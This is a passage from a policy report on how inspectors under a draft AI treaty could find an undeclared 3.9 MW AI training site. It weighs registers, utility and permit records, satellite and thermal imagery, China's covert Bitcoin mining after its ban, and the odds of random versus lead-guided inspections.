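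Chips that have not been made yet should be easier to track. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored building, and that this would work for small clusters as well as large ones. If it did, inspectors would need to search for undeclared sites only once, to find chips sold before tracking began. Millions of those chips already exist, and the test site could run on them for years.

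### Turning a mismatch into a lead

A reporting requirement does not by itself let officials identify those who ignore it. In the EU's first reporting round, about 1,400 of the estimated 2,199 data centers did not report, and the authorities had no complete list with which to identify the missing ones. To enforce a register, officials need a second record, kept by someone else for a different reason.

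In the Netherlands, the trade association counted 184 data centers and 104 reported, so at least 80 on the association's list had no report. An inspector could identify these by matching the two lists by address. Some would be under the 500 kW reporting threshold, some would have closed, and some would be duplicates, because the regulation requires a separate report for every location while a directory may list buildings or companies in its own way. The inspector would then visit the rest. In Germany, an estimated 121 data centers existed but did not report, and a small team could work through that many in a few months.

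Two lists also allow a rough estimate of how many sites are on neither. Ecologists use the method to estimate animal populations. If the first list has n₁ entries, the second has n₂, and m entries appear on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose, as an example, that 80 of the 104 reporting Dutch data centers were also among the association's 184. The estimated total would then be 104 × 184 / 80, or about 239. The two lists together would contain 208 different data centers, so about 31 would be on neither.

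The formula assumes that appearing on one list does not affect a site's chance of appearing on the other. That assumption fails when an owner keeps a site off both lists, and the estimate is then likely to be too low. An inspector who got an estimate of 31 missing data centers would know that the lists were incomplete, but could not rule out an undeclared site if the estimate were zero.

Mismatches between different kinds of record can be more revealing, because an owner has to deal with several offices to get a site running. Suppose a company in Loudoun County gets an electrical permit to add 4 MW to a warehouse, and the utility then bills it for a steady 3.9 MW. If the company has not declared any chips, the inspector has an address, an owner's name and a reason to visit. A cold-storage firm could have the same permit and bills, but its equipment tax return should list refrigeration units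 instead of $72 million of servers.

For a rented hall, the best check is to compare the landlord's list of tenants with separate records that name the tenant. A tax return or a delivery of 288 servers to the landlord's address would reveal a tenant that the landlord had left out. The building's permits and energy reports would look normal whether or not the landlord had listed the tenant.

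## Searching satellite and thermal images

A foreign inspector needs the host country's help to get meter, permit or tenant records, but not to get satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors can use satellites over any country, whereas drones and aircraft need access to its airspace. Satellites can also photograph every building in a hub, including those missing from the records. The images show only the outside, so an inspector has to recognize a computing site from its roof, yard and the equipment around it.

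### Recognizing a data center from above

Epoch AI looks for three features that together separate an AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building
- backup generators, which are plain rectangular units in a row, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks
- a substation, which in the United States usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it, but in China is often inside a building

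The test site would probably have only two of these features, a few cooling units and perhaps three generators. An ordinary distribution feeder can supply 3.9 MW, so the site may have no substation of its own.

The images also have to be sharp. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, most of a large data center's features are visible when each pixel covers 50 centimeters. The small fans on air-cooled equipment are usually distinct only when each pixel covers less than 30 centimeters. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-meter pixels. A building of 2,000 square meters fills about 20 of them, enough to show a new roof but not what is on it.

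Analysts usually know roughly where to look before they open an image. Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site in Indiana. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) started from a list of addresses and used images to check that each one matched a plausible building. The paper notes that images can be out of date and that an address may belong to another building on the same campus. Neither project tested whether an analyst could find a small site without a lead.

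Both projects also dealt with much larger facilities. The largest site in Epoch AI's data has 1,037 MW of IT power, about 346 times as much as the test site. The data cover seven sites in Virginia and 14 in Texas, a small fraction of the data centers in either state.

### Estimating power from the cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power a building can use. Epoch AI's researchers identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. They then estimate the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, and calculate:

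IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. The researchers calculate facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. In the test case, the ratio of facility power to IT power is 1.3.

At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what the cooling flow in the site's permit implied. Each fan can therefore remove about 15 MW of heat, nearly four times what the test site produces.

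Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. In practice, the estimates have been closer, at 77 to 118 percent of the other figures available for comparison, although the researchers had adjusted the model using some of the same data. They expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

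Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The standard Amazon building has no obvious fans outside, so the model cannot estimate its power.

An error of a factor of two would be acceptable for a building that contains only the test site. An analyst who correctly estimated the IT power at 3 MW would report a range of 1.5 to 6 MW, and even the low end is more than 70 times the power needed for 16 H100s, the draft treaty's registration limit. The larger problem is establishing that the cooling equipment serves computers at all.

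### What images add to company statements

The Federation of American Scientists compared images of two large data centers with what companies and officials had said about them. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna was building a 100 MW data center with 20 halls. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground, and an image from the previous day confirmed this, showing disturbed earth and the outline of the site. In April 2025, the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still incomplete in August. The company may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the data center clearly could not open by September 2025, its original target.

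The other case was Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis. In 2024, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from an aircraft showed 35 in April 2025. By October, 12 were visible, fewer than the 15 that officials had since approved. The images also showed a third substation whose size suggested a capacity of about 150 MW, close to what the local utility had announced. Estimates of the site's power based on its cooling equipment were much rougher, ranging from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The difference between the lowest and highest estimates equals the load of 77 test sites.

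In both cases, the analyst already knew the address and had a specific claim to check. An inspector could check a suspicious electrical permit the same way, by comparing images of the building from before and after the work. New cooling units and generators beside an old warehouse would support the suspicion, and the image dates would show roughly when the owner installed them.

The federation considers satellite images more useful for following a data center's construction than for discovering the site or tracking its operation. Its study covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and the federation warns that smaller ones may be in existing buildings that lack the distinctive features of a large campus.

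### A classifier that missed the small sites

The most direct evidence on small sites comes from a program that AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to classify whether a facility is a data center from satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

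The 3.2 MW miss is the most relevant because that site was almost the same size as the test site. But it is only one site, and the other three missed sites were much smaller. A classifier that recognized half of all small data centers would miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it doesn't establish where in that range the classifier starts to fail.

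Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites their perfect score above 10 MW is based on, so it is hard to weigh. If there were 30, for example, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. They also do not report a false-alarm rate. If a classifier wrongly flagged 2 percent of other buildings, inspectors would visit 200 of them needlessly for every 10,000 examined.

Nobody seems to have published a later test on sites this small. The Federation of American Scientists, writing after Clymer's work, described automated detection of data centers as "primarily conceptual" because it would need many training images and a reliable way to exclude other industrial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge their 10 MW limit depends on a single analysis. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

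### Why a few megawatts is hard to recognize

Koopmanschap and Barten explain the classifier's results by the cooling that each size of site needs. A 10 MW computing site fits in about 2,000 square meters and usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which produce cold water to cool the building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A group of tall cooling towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to attract attention.

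At 1 MW, designers normally choose air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices use the same equipment. At 0.1 MW, the whole site fits in a 12-meter container, and its outdoor units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43 percent of US commercial buildings.

The test site falls between the two larger sizes. Cooling towers would be uneconomical at 3.9 MW, so the site would probably have air-cooled chillers, which typically have a capacity of a few hundred tons each (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW). Four 300-ton chillers could remove all the site's heat, or five if the owner wanted a spare, and hospitals commonly have that many.

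The four chillers would be more unusual on a small building. As a rule of thumb, an office needs around 100 watts of cooling per square meter of floor, so a single-story office of 2,000 square meters would need 0.2 MW. The test site needs almost 20 times as much. An analyst who compared the chillers with the floor area would have good reason to ask what the building was for, although a food factory or cold store might also have far more cooling than an office. Four chillers would look normal on a building with 40,000 square meters of floor.

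Photographs from a drone or aircraft would make the chillers easier to count, because they can show details of a few centimeters and can be taken from the side. But they still show only the outside of a building, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to have the same limit as satellite images.

### How much heat a satellite could see

Thermal sensors measure the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit. They could help an inspector because computers keep producing heat at night, when a roof warmed only by the sun cools down. Each pixel from HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, covers ground as little as 3.5 meters across. Landsat 8 and 9, which the US government operates, have thermal pixels 100 meters across, and the VIIRS sensor on US weather satellites has pixels 375 meters across at best.

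The table divides the test site's 3.9 MW by the area of its building and by the area of a single pixel. For comparison, it does the same for a 60 MW data center with a footprint of 30,000 square meters. In figures published in the Arizona Daily Star, David Sailor, a geographer at Arizona State University, puts full sunlight at about 1,000 watts per square meter, heat from data centers at up to 6,000, and ordinary city heat at 10 to 100.

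| Area | Test site (W per m²) | 60 MW neighbor (W per m²) |
|---|---|---|
| The building's footprint | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| One Landsat pixel, 10,000 m² | 390 | 2,000 |
| One VIIRS pixel, about 141,000 m² | 28 | 430 |

The test site gives off about twice as much heat per square meter of its footprint as full sunlight delivers, and almost as much as its much larger neighbor. HotSat-2 would cover the building with about 160 pixels, so its images might show the chillers as warm spots. Averaged over a Landsat pixel, the site's heat is less than the difference roof color can make. A dark roof that absorbs 90 percent of full sunlight takes in 600 watts per square meter more than a white roof that absorbs 30 percent. In a VIIRS pixel, the test site adds no more heat than ordinary city activity does, and a 60 MW building in the same pixel would add 15 times as much as the test site.

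These figures overstate what a satellite can measure, because fans carry most of the heat away in warm air, and thermal sensors mostly measure the surfaces below that air. A roof at 27 °C would have to heat up to about 180 °C to radiate another 1,950 watts per square meter, and real roofs stay far cooler. The useful signal comes from the smaller amount of heat that warms the chillers, the roof and the electrical equipment.

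Published examples of thermal monitoring involve sites much larger than a few megawatts. SatVu (2025), which operates HotSat-2, released a thermal image with 3.5-meter resolution of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, one of the largest US data centers, and claims that it shows activity inside the facility in near real time. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* concluded that a 50 MW building at a data center in Vineland was not operating, although its reported start date was October 2025. Both companies sell monitoring, so they have an interest in promoting thermal images. A bitcoin mine and an AI training site of the same size would also give off the same heat.

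### Temperatures measured around data centers

An inspector with access to the streets could measure the air instead. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes how Sailor and his colleagues did this in Phoenix between June and October 2025. They mounted fast temperature sensors on several cars and drove upwind and downwind of four data centers at the same time. The facilities ranged from 36 to 169 MW and mostly used air for cooling.

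Rediff's *How Data Centres Contribute To Urban Heat Islands* (2026) quotes the published paper's results from five drives. Air downwind of the data centers averaged 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than air upwind, with a maximum difference of 2.2 °C. The researchers detected the warming up to 500 meters from a site's perimeter. Five drives are a small sample, and the team plans to measure at more times and in more weather conditions.

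The smallest of these data centers was about nine times as large as the test site. If warming is proportional to power, the test site would warm the downwind air by about 0.1 °C, even if the averages came from that smallest facility. A parking lot or a patch of trees could easily make a larger difference. A hub may also have several data centers within 500 meters, each with its own plume of warm air. Street measurements might help confirm that a large building is running, but they are unlikely to locate the test site.

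*Data centers are so hot their 'heat island' effect is raising temperatures* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports researchers' finding that data centers raise temperatures up to six miles away. An effect that wide might make even a small site detectable, but data centers seem to release too little heat to produce it. A circle with a six-mile radius covers about 290 square kilometers. Across that area, a 1,000 MW data center would add only about 3.4 watts per square meter, less than ordinary city heat, and the test site would add about a hundredth of a watt per square meter.

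The blogger Andy Masley offers a simpler explanation for the satellite data behind the claim. Satellites measure surface temperature, so replacing grass with a roof raises the reading even if the building is empty. Eastman (2026), in *New Study Pours Cold Water on Data Center 'Heat Island' Fears*, describes research near Tokyo that found little evidence of widespread surface warming from data centers' waste heat. The article appeared on a partisan website and is weak evidence by itself, but its conclusion fits the arithmetic. An inspector who finds a warmer patch of land may therefore be seeing only the effect of a new building, which could as easily be a warehouse.

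### Overlooking a building and misjudging it

An image search can fail because nobody notices the building, or because an analyst looks at it and cannot tell it from its neighbors. More images can fix only the first problem. The Federation of American Scientists gives image prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At $300, covering Singapore's roughly 735 square kilometers once would cost about $220,000, which a government could afford. Clouds would delay the work there, and analysts would need time to examine every roof.

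Clymer's classifier failed in the other way: it had images of the 3.2 MW site but did not classify it as a data center. More pictures of the same roof might not have helped if the equipment looked like a hospital's. The inspector would need other evidence, such as a meter record showing a steady 3.9 MW or a permit for the electrical work. An image search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a hub has no undeclared site, even if analysts have looked at every building.

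If the test site rents a hall in a large colocation building, the inspector has already noticed the building and knows that it is a data center. But the tenant adds no new outline to find, because the walls, generators and substation were already there. The landlord has usually already installed enough cooling for the whole building, so the number of chillers may stay the same when the hall goes into use.

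The cooling model cannot reveal the tenant either, because it estimates how much power a building could support rather than how much it is using. For the 46 MW of IT power in a 60 MW building, a factor of 1.4 in either direction gives a range of 33 to 65 MW, and the width of that range is more than ten times the tenant's 3 MW. A thermal image might show some equipment running warmer, but the tenant would raise the building's total heat by only about 7 percent.

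## Comparing a hub with an isolated site

A rented hall in a hub is hard to find because it is among so many legitimate ones. The same 3 MW in a farming district would have few similar sites nearby, but also few people whose job is to notice it. Koopmanschap and Barten rate detection methods by a site's size and whether someone is hiding it, not by its location, so an inspector has to use other evidence to compare the two settings. They also conclude that if someone is hiding chips, inspectors cannot rule out the existence of sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The test site has only 2,300 to 3,500, so an inspector could miss it in either setting.

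### How a hub hides a site

In a hub, little about the test site is unusual. Trucks deliver servers every day, so 288 more servers attract no attention. Technicians who can install them already work nearby. The power lines and fiber are usually in place too, and the owner may not need construction that would bring in a utility crew or a permit officer.

The number of legitimate sites of this size is also growing. Knight Frank reports that more operators in Europe want facilities of 1 to 10 MW near large cities, mainly for inference (running a trained model to answer users' requests). Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, an article on CBRE's mid-2026 survey, reports that the firm sees early demand in the United States for urban sites of 2 to 20 MW. If a tenth of Frankfurt's latest annual growth of 229 MW came as 5 MW facilities, the hub would gain four or five a year.

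Small AI companies also take leftover space in older buildings. Knight Frank reports strong demand from "neo-clouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, and says they have quickly filled space that landlords once thought they could not let. Developers in some US regions are also converting underused industrial buildings into data centers. A permit for heavy electrical work in an old warehouse is therefore weaker evidence in a hub than elsewhere.

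These new look-alikes would cause less trouble under the draft treaty than you would expect from their number. A 1 MW inference site could hold about 770 H100s, 48 times the registration threshold, so its owner would have to declare it. The inspector could then cross it off the list of unexplained buildings. The remaining look-alikes have no AI chips to declare, such as cold stores and halls full of ordinary servers. An inference company could still declare its chips and use them for training, but inspectors would have to monitor a site they already knew about to find that out.

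### Where scarcity exposes a new tenant

Hubs are also short of space. The table uses CBRE's figures to show how much of the available capacity the test site would need. The American figures are for the second quarter of 2026, from CBRE's mid-year release. The others are inventory multiplied by vacancy, both from CBRE's first-quarter survey. The last column divides the space tenants already hold by the size of the test site.

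| Hub | Available capacity (MW) | Test site's share | Space already leased, in test sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | 10.8 | 28% | 1,495 |
| Phoenix | 12.1 | 25% | 352 |
| Singapore | 16.4 | 18% | 268 |
| Dallas | 39.6 | 8% | 464 |
| Frankfurt | 61.1 | 5% | 387 |
| Amsterdam | 59.6 | 5% | 191 |

Northern Virginia is by far the largest hub, yet it has room for only three test sites. Even those might not fit, because the available 10.8 MW may be scattered across several buildings. Data Center Frontier reports that tenants there have trouble finding even 5 to 10 MW in one block. W.Media's *Hyperscale, AI drive APAC’S DC growth amid power, regulatory constraints* (2026) reports that Singapore's space is also fragmented and that many older buildings there cannot support AI equipment. An inspector could ask the few landlords with suitable space who has inquired about it.

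The share of a hub's available capacity that the test site would need changes quickly. CBRE's first-quarter figures imply that Dallas had 22.5 MW available, and the site would have needed 13 percent of it. Three months later, it would have needed 8 percent of what was available.

A new lease is less conspicuous among many others. In the first half of 2026, the space in use in Northern Virginia grew by 467.7 MW, equal to 156 test sites of 3 MW each. Most tenants sign long before they move in, and tenants had already committed to all the capacity due there in 2026. An inspector who looks only at vacant halls would miss a tenant who reserved 3 MW in an unfinished building, so the request to landlords should also cover leases in unfinished buildings.

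Scarcity also gives landlords a choice of tenants. Asking rents for 3 to 10 MW of capacity rose by 8.3 percent in six months, more than for any other size. Knight Frank says that investors now treat a tenant's credit as critical and that many want to know who the tenant's own customers are. An inspector could learn more about a tenant's business from the landlord's credit file than from any public register. But landlords ask these questions to protect the rent, and a tenant with enough money might satisfy the landlord without explaining what its computers do.

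Some leases now require tenants to pay for 60 to 85 percent of their reserved power, or 1.8 to 2.6 MW for a 3 MW hall, whether or not they use it. This gives landlords another reason to keep good meter records. It also encourages ordinary tenants to fill their halls, so a hall that runs close to its limit is less suspicious.

The argument from scarcity applies only to new leases. A company that already rents a hall can replace its old servers with AI chips without signing anything or changing the available capacity. Tenants hold more than 99 percent of Northern Virginia's colocation space, which is enough for nearly 1,500 test sites. Even in Amsterdam, they hold enough for 191.

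Replacing the equipment may still leave evidence. AI servers produce more heat per rack than ordinary servers, and many need liquid cooling. Data Center Frontier reports that converting an air-cooled building to liquid cooling can take more than six months. The work involves contractors, deliveries and often a permit. But the H100 also comes in air-cooled servers, so a hall with enough cooling might need little work. In that case the inspector depends on the submeter, the tax return or the seller's delivery records.

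### Queues, opposition and official limits

Anyone who needs a new grid connection in a crowded hub must request it, often years ahead. Dominion Energy now handles large requests in batches, which lengthens the wait. In Dallas, developers need so much capital to hold a place in the queue that outside investors have begun to finance the deposits. A utility's list of applicants, with their locations and requested power, would help an inspector find large projects. But a 3.9 MW request may go through an ordinary process rather than the one for large loads.

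Residents also scrutinize data centers. CBRE describes winning local support as a constraint "on par with power procurement", according to Data Center Frontier. Zoning disputes can stop a project even after the developer has found power and fiber. They also produce hearings, maps and newspaper reports, and give opponents a reason to report unexplained construction. This scrutiny helps reveal a new building but does little to reveal activity in a rented hall, because residents cannot see a tenant move in.

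Official limits work in a similar way. W.Media's *FLAP-D markets plagued by grid constraints and moratoriums* (2026) reports that Amsterdam has a moratorium on new data centers above 70 MW and that some municipalities around Frankfurt restrict them through rezoning. Grid upgrades in central Frankfurt are unlikely before the 2030s. The test site draws about an eighteenth of Amsterdam's limit, so the moratorium would not apply to it, but the power shortage might still affect it. In Singapore, where the government allocates new capacity, an unapproved data center would stand out.

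Arizona put a three-year pause on new sales-tax exemptions for data centers, and companies rushed to apply before it began. An inspector in Phoenix could compare those applications with the declared sites. At a sales tax of 5 percent, for example, $72 million of chips would cost another $3.6 million, so an ordinary buyer had good reason to apply. But the owner of an undeclared site could have not applied and paid the tax instead.

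Most of this scrutiny comes from people worried about very large projects. New York State, for instance, paused environmental permits only for new data centers of 50 MW or more. The effects of scarcity that help in detecting a few megawatts are that the landlord keeps records and the utility has less spare power to hand out.

### What an isolated site gives away

If an isolated site uses the grid, the electrical evidence is better than it would be inside a hub. A rural feeder may carry much less than the 10 MW in the earlier example. If it carried 5 MW before the site opened, the site would raise its load by 78 percent, and the utility would probably have to strengthen the line.

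Images of an isolated site are also easier to interpret. Four large chillers behind a barn are harder to explain than four in a business park, and no neighboring data center adds its heat to a thermal image. The limits on image detail are the same as in a hub, but an analyst who has the right location sees fewer similar buildings that could cause confusion.

Finding the location is the difficult part. Developers now look for sites up to 40 kilometers from Frankfurt. A circle of that radius covers about 5,000 square kilometers, while Germany covers about 357,000. Outside the circle, buildings such as food factories and large cold stores can resemble the test site. If there is one such building for every 500 square kilometers, the inspector would have about 700 candidates, spread across the country and served by many utilities and permit offices.

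Fewer people would notice an isolated site. A small rural permit office may have no experience with data centers. There is no colocation landlord with a tenant list, and technicians from other companies may never visit. But neighbors would probably notice the construction and the noise, and the inspector would need only one complaint to learn the address.

Remote data centers are also less unusual than they were. Oxford Economics' *Tech companies shift metro strategy for new data centers* (2026) finds that the largest technology companies are choosing less populated areas, partly to avoid opposition in big cities. Most of these projects are hundreds of times larger than the 3.9 MW test site, so they would do little to hide it. But they may make rural officials more familiar with what a data center looks like.

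If the site generates its own power, the utility has no account to search, but there is other evidence. A diesel plant producing 3.9 MW around the clock would burn roughly 25,000 liters a day, close to a full road tanker. A gas plant would normally have a pipeline connection and a gas meter. Because solar panels produce nothing at night, a solar-powered site would need something like 20 MW of them, covering at least 20 hectares, or about 2,000 pixels in the free Sentinel-2 images. An inspector in a rural district therefore needs fuel and gas records as well as electricity records. A site beside an existing power plant is harder to detect, since the only sign may be a gap between what the plant generates and what it sends to the grid.

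### Covert mining in China after the 2021 ban

Nobody has run a controlled search for hidden AI sites in both a hub and the countryside. The closest large-scale evidence comes from China, which banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021. Miners' computers make repeated guesses to verify transactions, and the number of guesses per second is called the hashrate. One exahash per second (EH/s) is 10¹⁸ guesses per second. The table gives estimates of China's share of all Bitcoin mining.

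| Period | China's share | Hashrate (EH/s) | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75% | – | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | – | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | 0 | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30.5 | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 40 | Cambridge |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | 145 | Hashrate Index |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | 115 | Hashrate Index |

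The first two figures come from Fortune's report on the Cambridge data (2021). The next three come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The last two come from two reports titled *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, one by Hashrate Index (2025) and one by Philpot (2026).

According to these figures, mining fell to zero for two months, and then more than a fifth of the world's total reappeared at once. The Cambridge researchers doubt this, because miners could not have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. More likely, many never stopped and at first routed their connections through other countries to appear to be abroad. If so, the zero was a failure of detection just after the ban, when an inspector would most have wanted to know whether the ban had worked.

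The method explains how this could happen. Most miners join pools, which combine the work of many machines and share the earnings. A few pools gave Cambridge the locations of their members' internet addresses, added up by country. According to Cambridge, the sample covered between 32 and 38 percent of the world's hashrate and was dominated by pools once based in China. The same data put 3.1 percent of mining in Germany and 2.0 percent in Ireland, where the researchers knew of no significant mining.

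We can still estimate a rough lower limit by assuming that in September 2021 every Chinese miner belonged to the sampled pools, which then had 38 percent of the hashrate. China's true share would have been 22.3 percent of that 38 percent, or about 8.5 percent of the total, which equals 11.6 EH/s. At 50 joules per trillion guesses, a plausible average for machines of the time, this mining would have used about 580 MW, as much as 149 test sites. Foreign miners had little reason to pretend to be in China after the ban, so it is hard to attribute this remaining activity to false locations.

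The later estimates use different evidence. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes a weighted blend of pool data, sales of mining machines and use of particular firmware (the software built into the machines), so the share does not continue the Cambridge series. If the machines behind Philpot's 115 EH/s use 20 to 30 joules per trillion guesses, they draw 2.3 to 3.5 GW. Even if his figure were ten times too high, the country would still have the equivalent of at least 59 test sites five years after the ban.

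China's hashrate fell by 8 percent in a year, which Philpot attributes partly to enforcement in Xinjiang, a large and thinly populated region in the west. Low Bitcoin prices had also made miners in many countries switch off older machines, so the decline does not measure how well the enforcement worked.

### Where officials found the miners

The cases that officials published were mostly in populated areas. In the coastal province of Jiangsu, they identified 4,502 internet addresses connected with mining. The miners were mainly in cities such as Suzhou, Xuzhou and Nanjing, according to Forkast's *China’s Zhejiang province busts covert crypto mining operations*. Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) reported that about a fifth of the addresses belonged to public institutions. According to a Forkast report, Jiangsu also acted against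 miners who operated "in the name of data centers", so some had apparently used legitimate facilities as cover.

A private search had similar results. CoinDesk's *China’s Qihoo 360 Built Crypto Mining Monitoring Software to Support Crackdown* (2021) reports that the security company Qihoo 360 counted an average of 109,000 active mining addresses a day in November 2021. Most were in Jiangsu and three other populous coastal provinces, on home connections, company lines and data-center networks. Qihoo was offering its monitoring system to government agencies, so it had an interest in showing that the problem was large.

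Yet estimates of mining volume point to a remote region. Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) linked the resurgence of mining in China to Xinjiang and mentioned rumors of police raids there. The Cambridge researchers say that covert miners relied on small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. Both settings therefore contained hidden computing, but the published cases cannot show which hid it better, because officials searching by internet address would find more of it where there are more connections.

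Most of the operations in Jiangsu were also tiny. Together they used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average load of 10.8 MW, or 2.4 kW per address. Three test sites would draw more than that total, and one would draw as much power as 1,600 of these addresses. The Block reported that many large mines had shut while small ones, some of them in homes, were multiplying. A miner can split its machines among apartments with little loss, but a training run needs thousands of chips joined by fast connections. The survival of home miners is therefore weak evidence about whether a 3 MW hall could escape detection.

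Some mines of several megawatts probably survived the first months of the ban, though the evidence is indirect. At 2.4 kW each, Qihoo's 109,000 addresses would have drawn about 260 MW, less than half of the lower limit of 580 MW. So either some addresses belonged to much larger operations, or the search missed such operations.

An inspector looking for AI training would also lack the network traffic that led officials to many of these miners. Mining machines have to stay in contact with a pool, and investigators can trace that traffic to an address and then to an electricity account. A training run can proceed inside one building without that contact. Chinese officials' other method, checking for abnormal power use, would still apply, and Malaysia's utility has used it to find much smaller mines.

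A ban can also fail because the government itself breaks it. In Venezuela, Bitcoin mining grew by about 20 percent in a quarter even though the country had reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026. Philpot quotes an analyst who says the state runs most of the mining there. A foreign inspector dealing with such a government could not count on help from the utility, the police or the permit office, whether the site was in a city or outside one.

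### Random inspections and leads

Suppose a hub has 200 buildings or halls that look alike from outside, and one of them is the test site. An inspector who visits 20 at random has a 10 percent chance of finding it. Reaching a 90 percent chance would take 180 visits. These odds hold only if inspectors recognize the site once they are inside.

The odds improve if one operation uses several locations. If 10 of the 200 belong to it, the chance that 20 random visits miss them all is

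(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34

The inspector therefore has about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one site, and 51 visits would raise that to 95 percent. Finding one site may also lead to the others through a shared owner, supplier or bank account. Ten test sites with H100s could together perform about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, ignoring losses from dividing the run among them, so the operations that could train the largest models are also the most exposed to random inspection.

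For a single site, leads help far more than extra visits. If a comparison of meter records and permits flagged 80 percent of real sites and 10 percent of buildings without one, it would flag about 20 of the 199 look-alikes. If it also flagged the test site, the inspector would have 21 candidates and could visit 20 of them. The overall chance of finding the site would be 0.80 × 20/21, or about 76 percent. A second, independent check with the same error rates would shorten the list further.

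| How the inspector chooses | Visits | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| At random from 200 | 20 | 10% |
| From those flagged by one check | 20 | 76% |
| Only those flagged by both checks | About 3 | 64% |

Visiting only the buildings that both checks flag saves 17 visits but misses more real sites. An inspector with time for 20 visits would start with these and then move on to buildings that only one check flags. The checks also have to be independent, because the second adds nothing if the same false customer record makes both wrong.

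In Zhejiang, another coastal province, officials traced 184 suspicious internet addresses to 77 public bodies, and on-site visits confirmed mining at 119 addresses belonging to 20 of them. Following these leads therefore uncovered mining at 26 percent of the bodies, compared with a success rate of half a percent for each random visit in the example. In another report, Forkast counted 34 public bodies that had mined deliberately and 32 whose computers had been infected with malicious software, so even inspectors with good leads need time to establish who is responsible.

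A failed search is also stronger evidence that a hub has no undeclared site when leads guide the visits. Suppose the inspector initially thinks it equally likely that the hub has one undeclared site or none. If 20 random visits find nothing, the probability of a site falls only from 50 to 47 percent. If 20 visits guided by the single check find nothing, it falls to about 19 percent. That may be low enough for the inspector to move on to another hub, but it is hardly low enough to certify that this one has no undeclared site.

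Random visits are less likely to succeed among the 700 rural candidates, where 20 visits would find the site only 3 percent of the time. But a rural building is easier to judge from its records and images. If a check flagged only 2 percent of innocent buildings, it would produce 14 false leads, and the inspector could visit them all. The chance of finding the site would then be 80 percent, the same as the chance that the check flags it. If the site generated its own power and the check relied on utility records, that figure might fall to 30 percent or lower. These rates are only examples, but they show that an isolated site is easier to find if some record covers the district and much harder if none does.

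### Each check in both settings

| Check | In a hub | At an isolated site | Better for the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional load | Too small to see | Too small to see | Neither |
| Feeder load | Clear for a separate building, weak for a tenant | Clear if the site uses the grid | Isolated site |
| Utility account | The landlord's account covers a tenant | The site's own, unless it generates its power | Isolated site on the grid |
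| Energy register | Landlord reports a total for the building | Operator must report in the EU | Isolated site in the EU |
| Permits | Similar to many others | Unusual, but often harder to obtain | Depends on the office |
| Leases and tenant lists | Landlord has both | Usually none | Hub |
| Chip deliveries | An ordinary address for servers | An unusual address | Isolated site |
| Satellite and thermal images | Nothing new for a tenant | Distinctive equipment, large search area | Isolated site, with a lead |
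| Tips | Many landlords and technicians | Few people, but construction is noticeable | Hub |
| 20 random visits | 10% of 200 candidates | 3% of 700 candidates | Hub |

An inspector who already has an address will usually learn more at an isolated site, because the records and images there concern one building. For an inspector without an address, a hub is the better place to search if the inspector can compel landlords to answer. Otherwise, training by a tenant in a hub is probably the hardest to detect.

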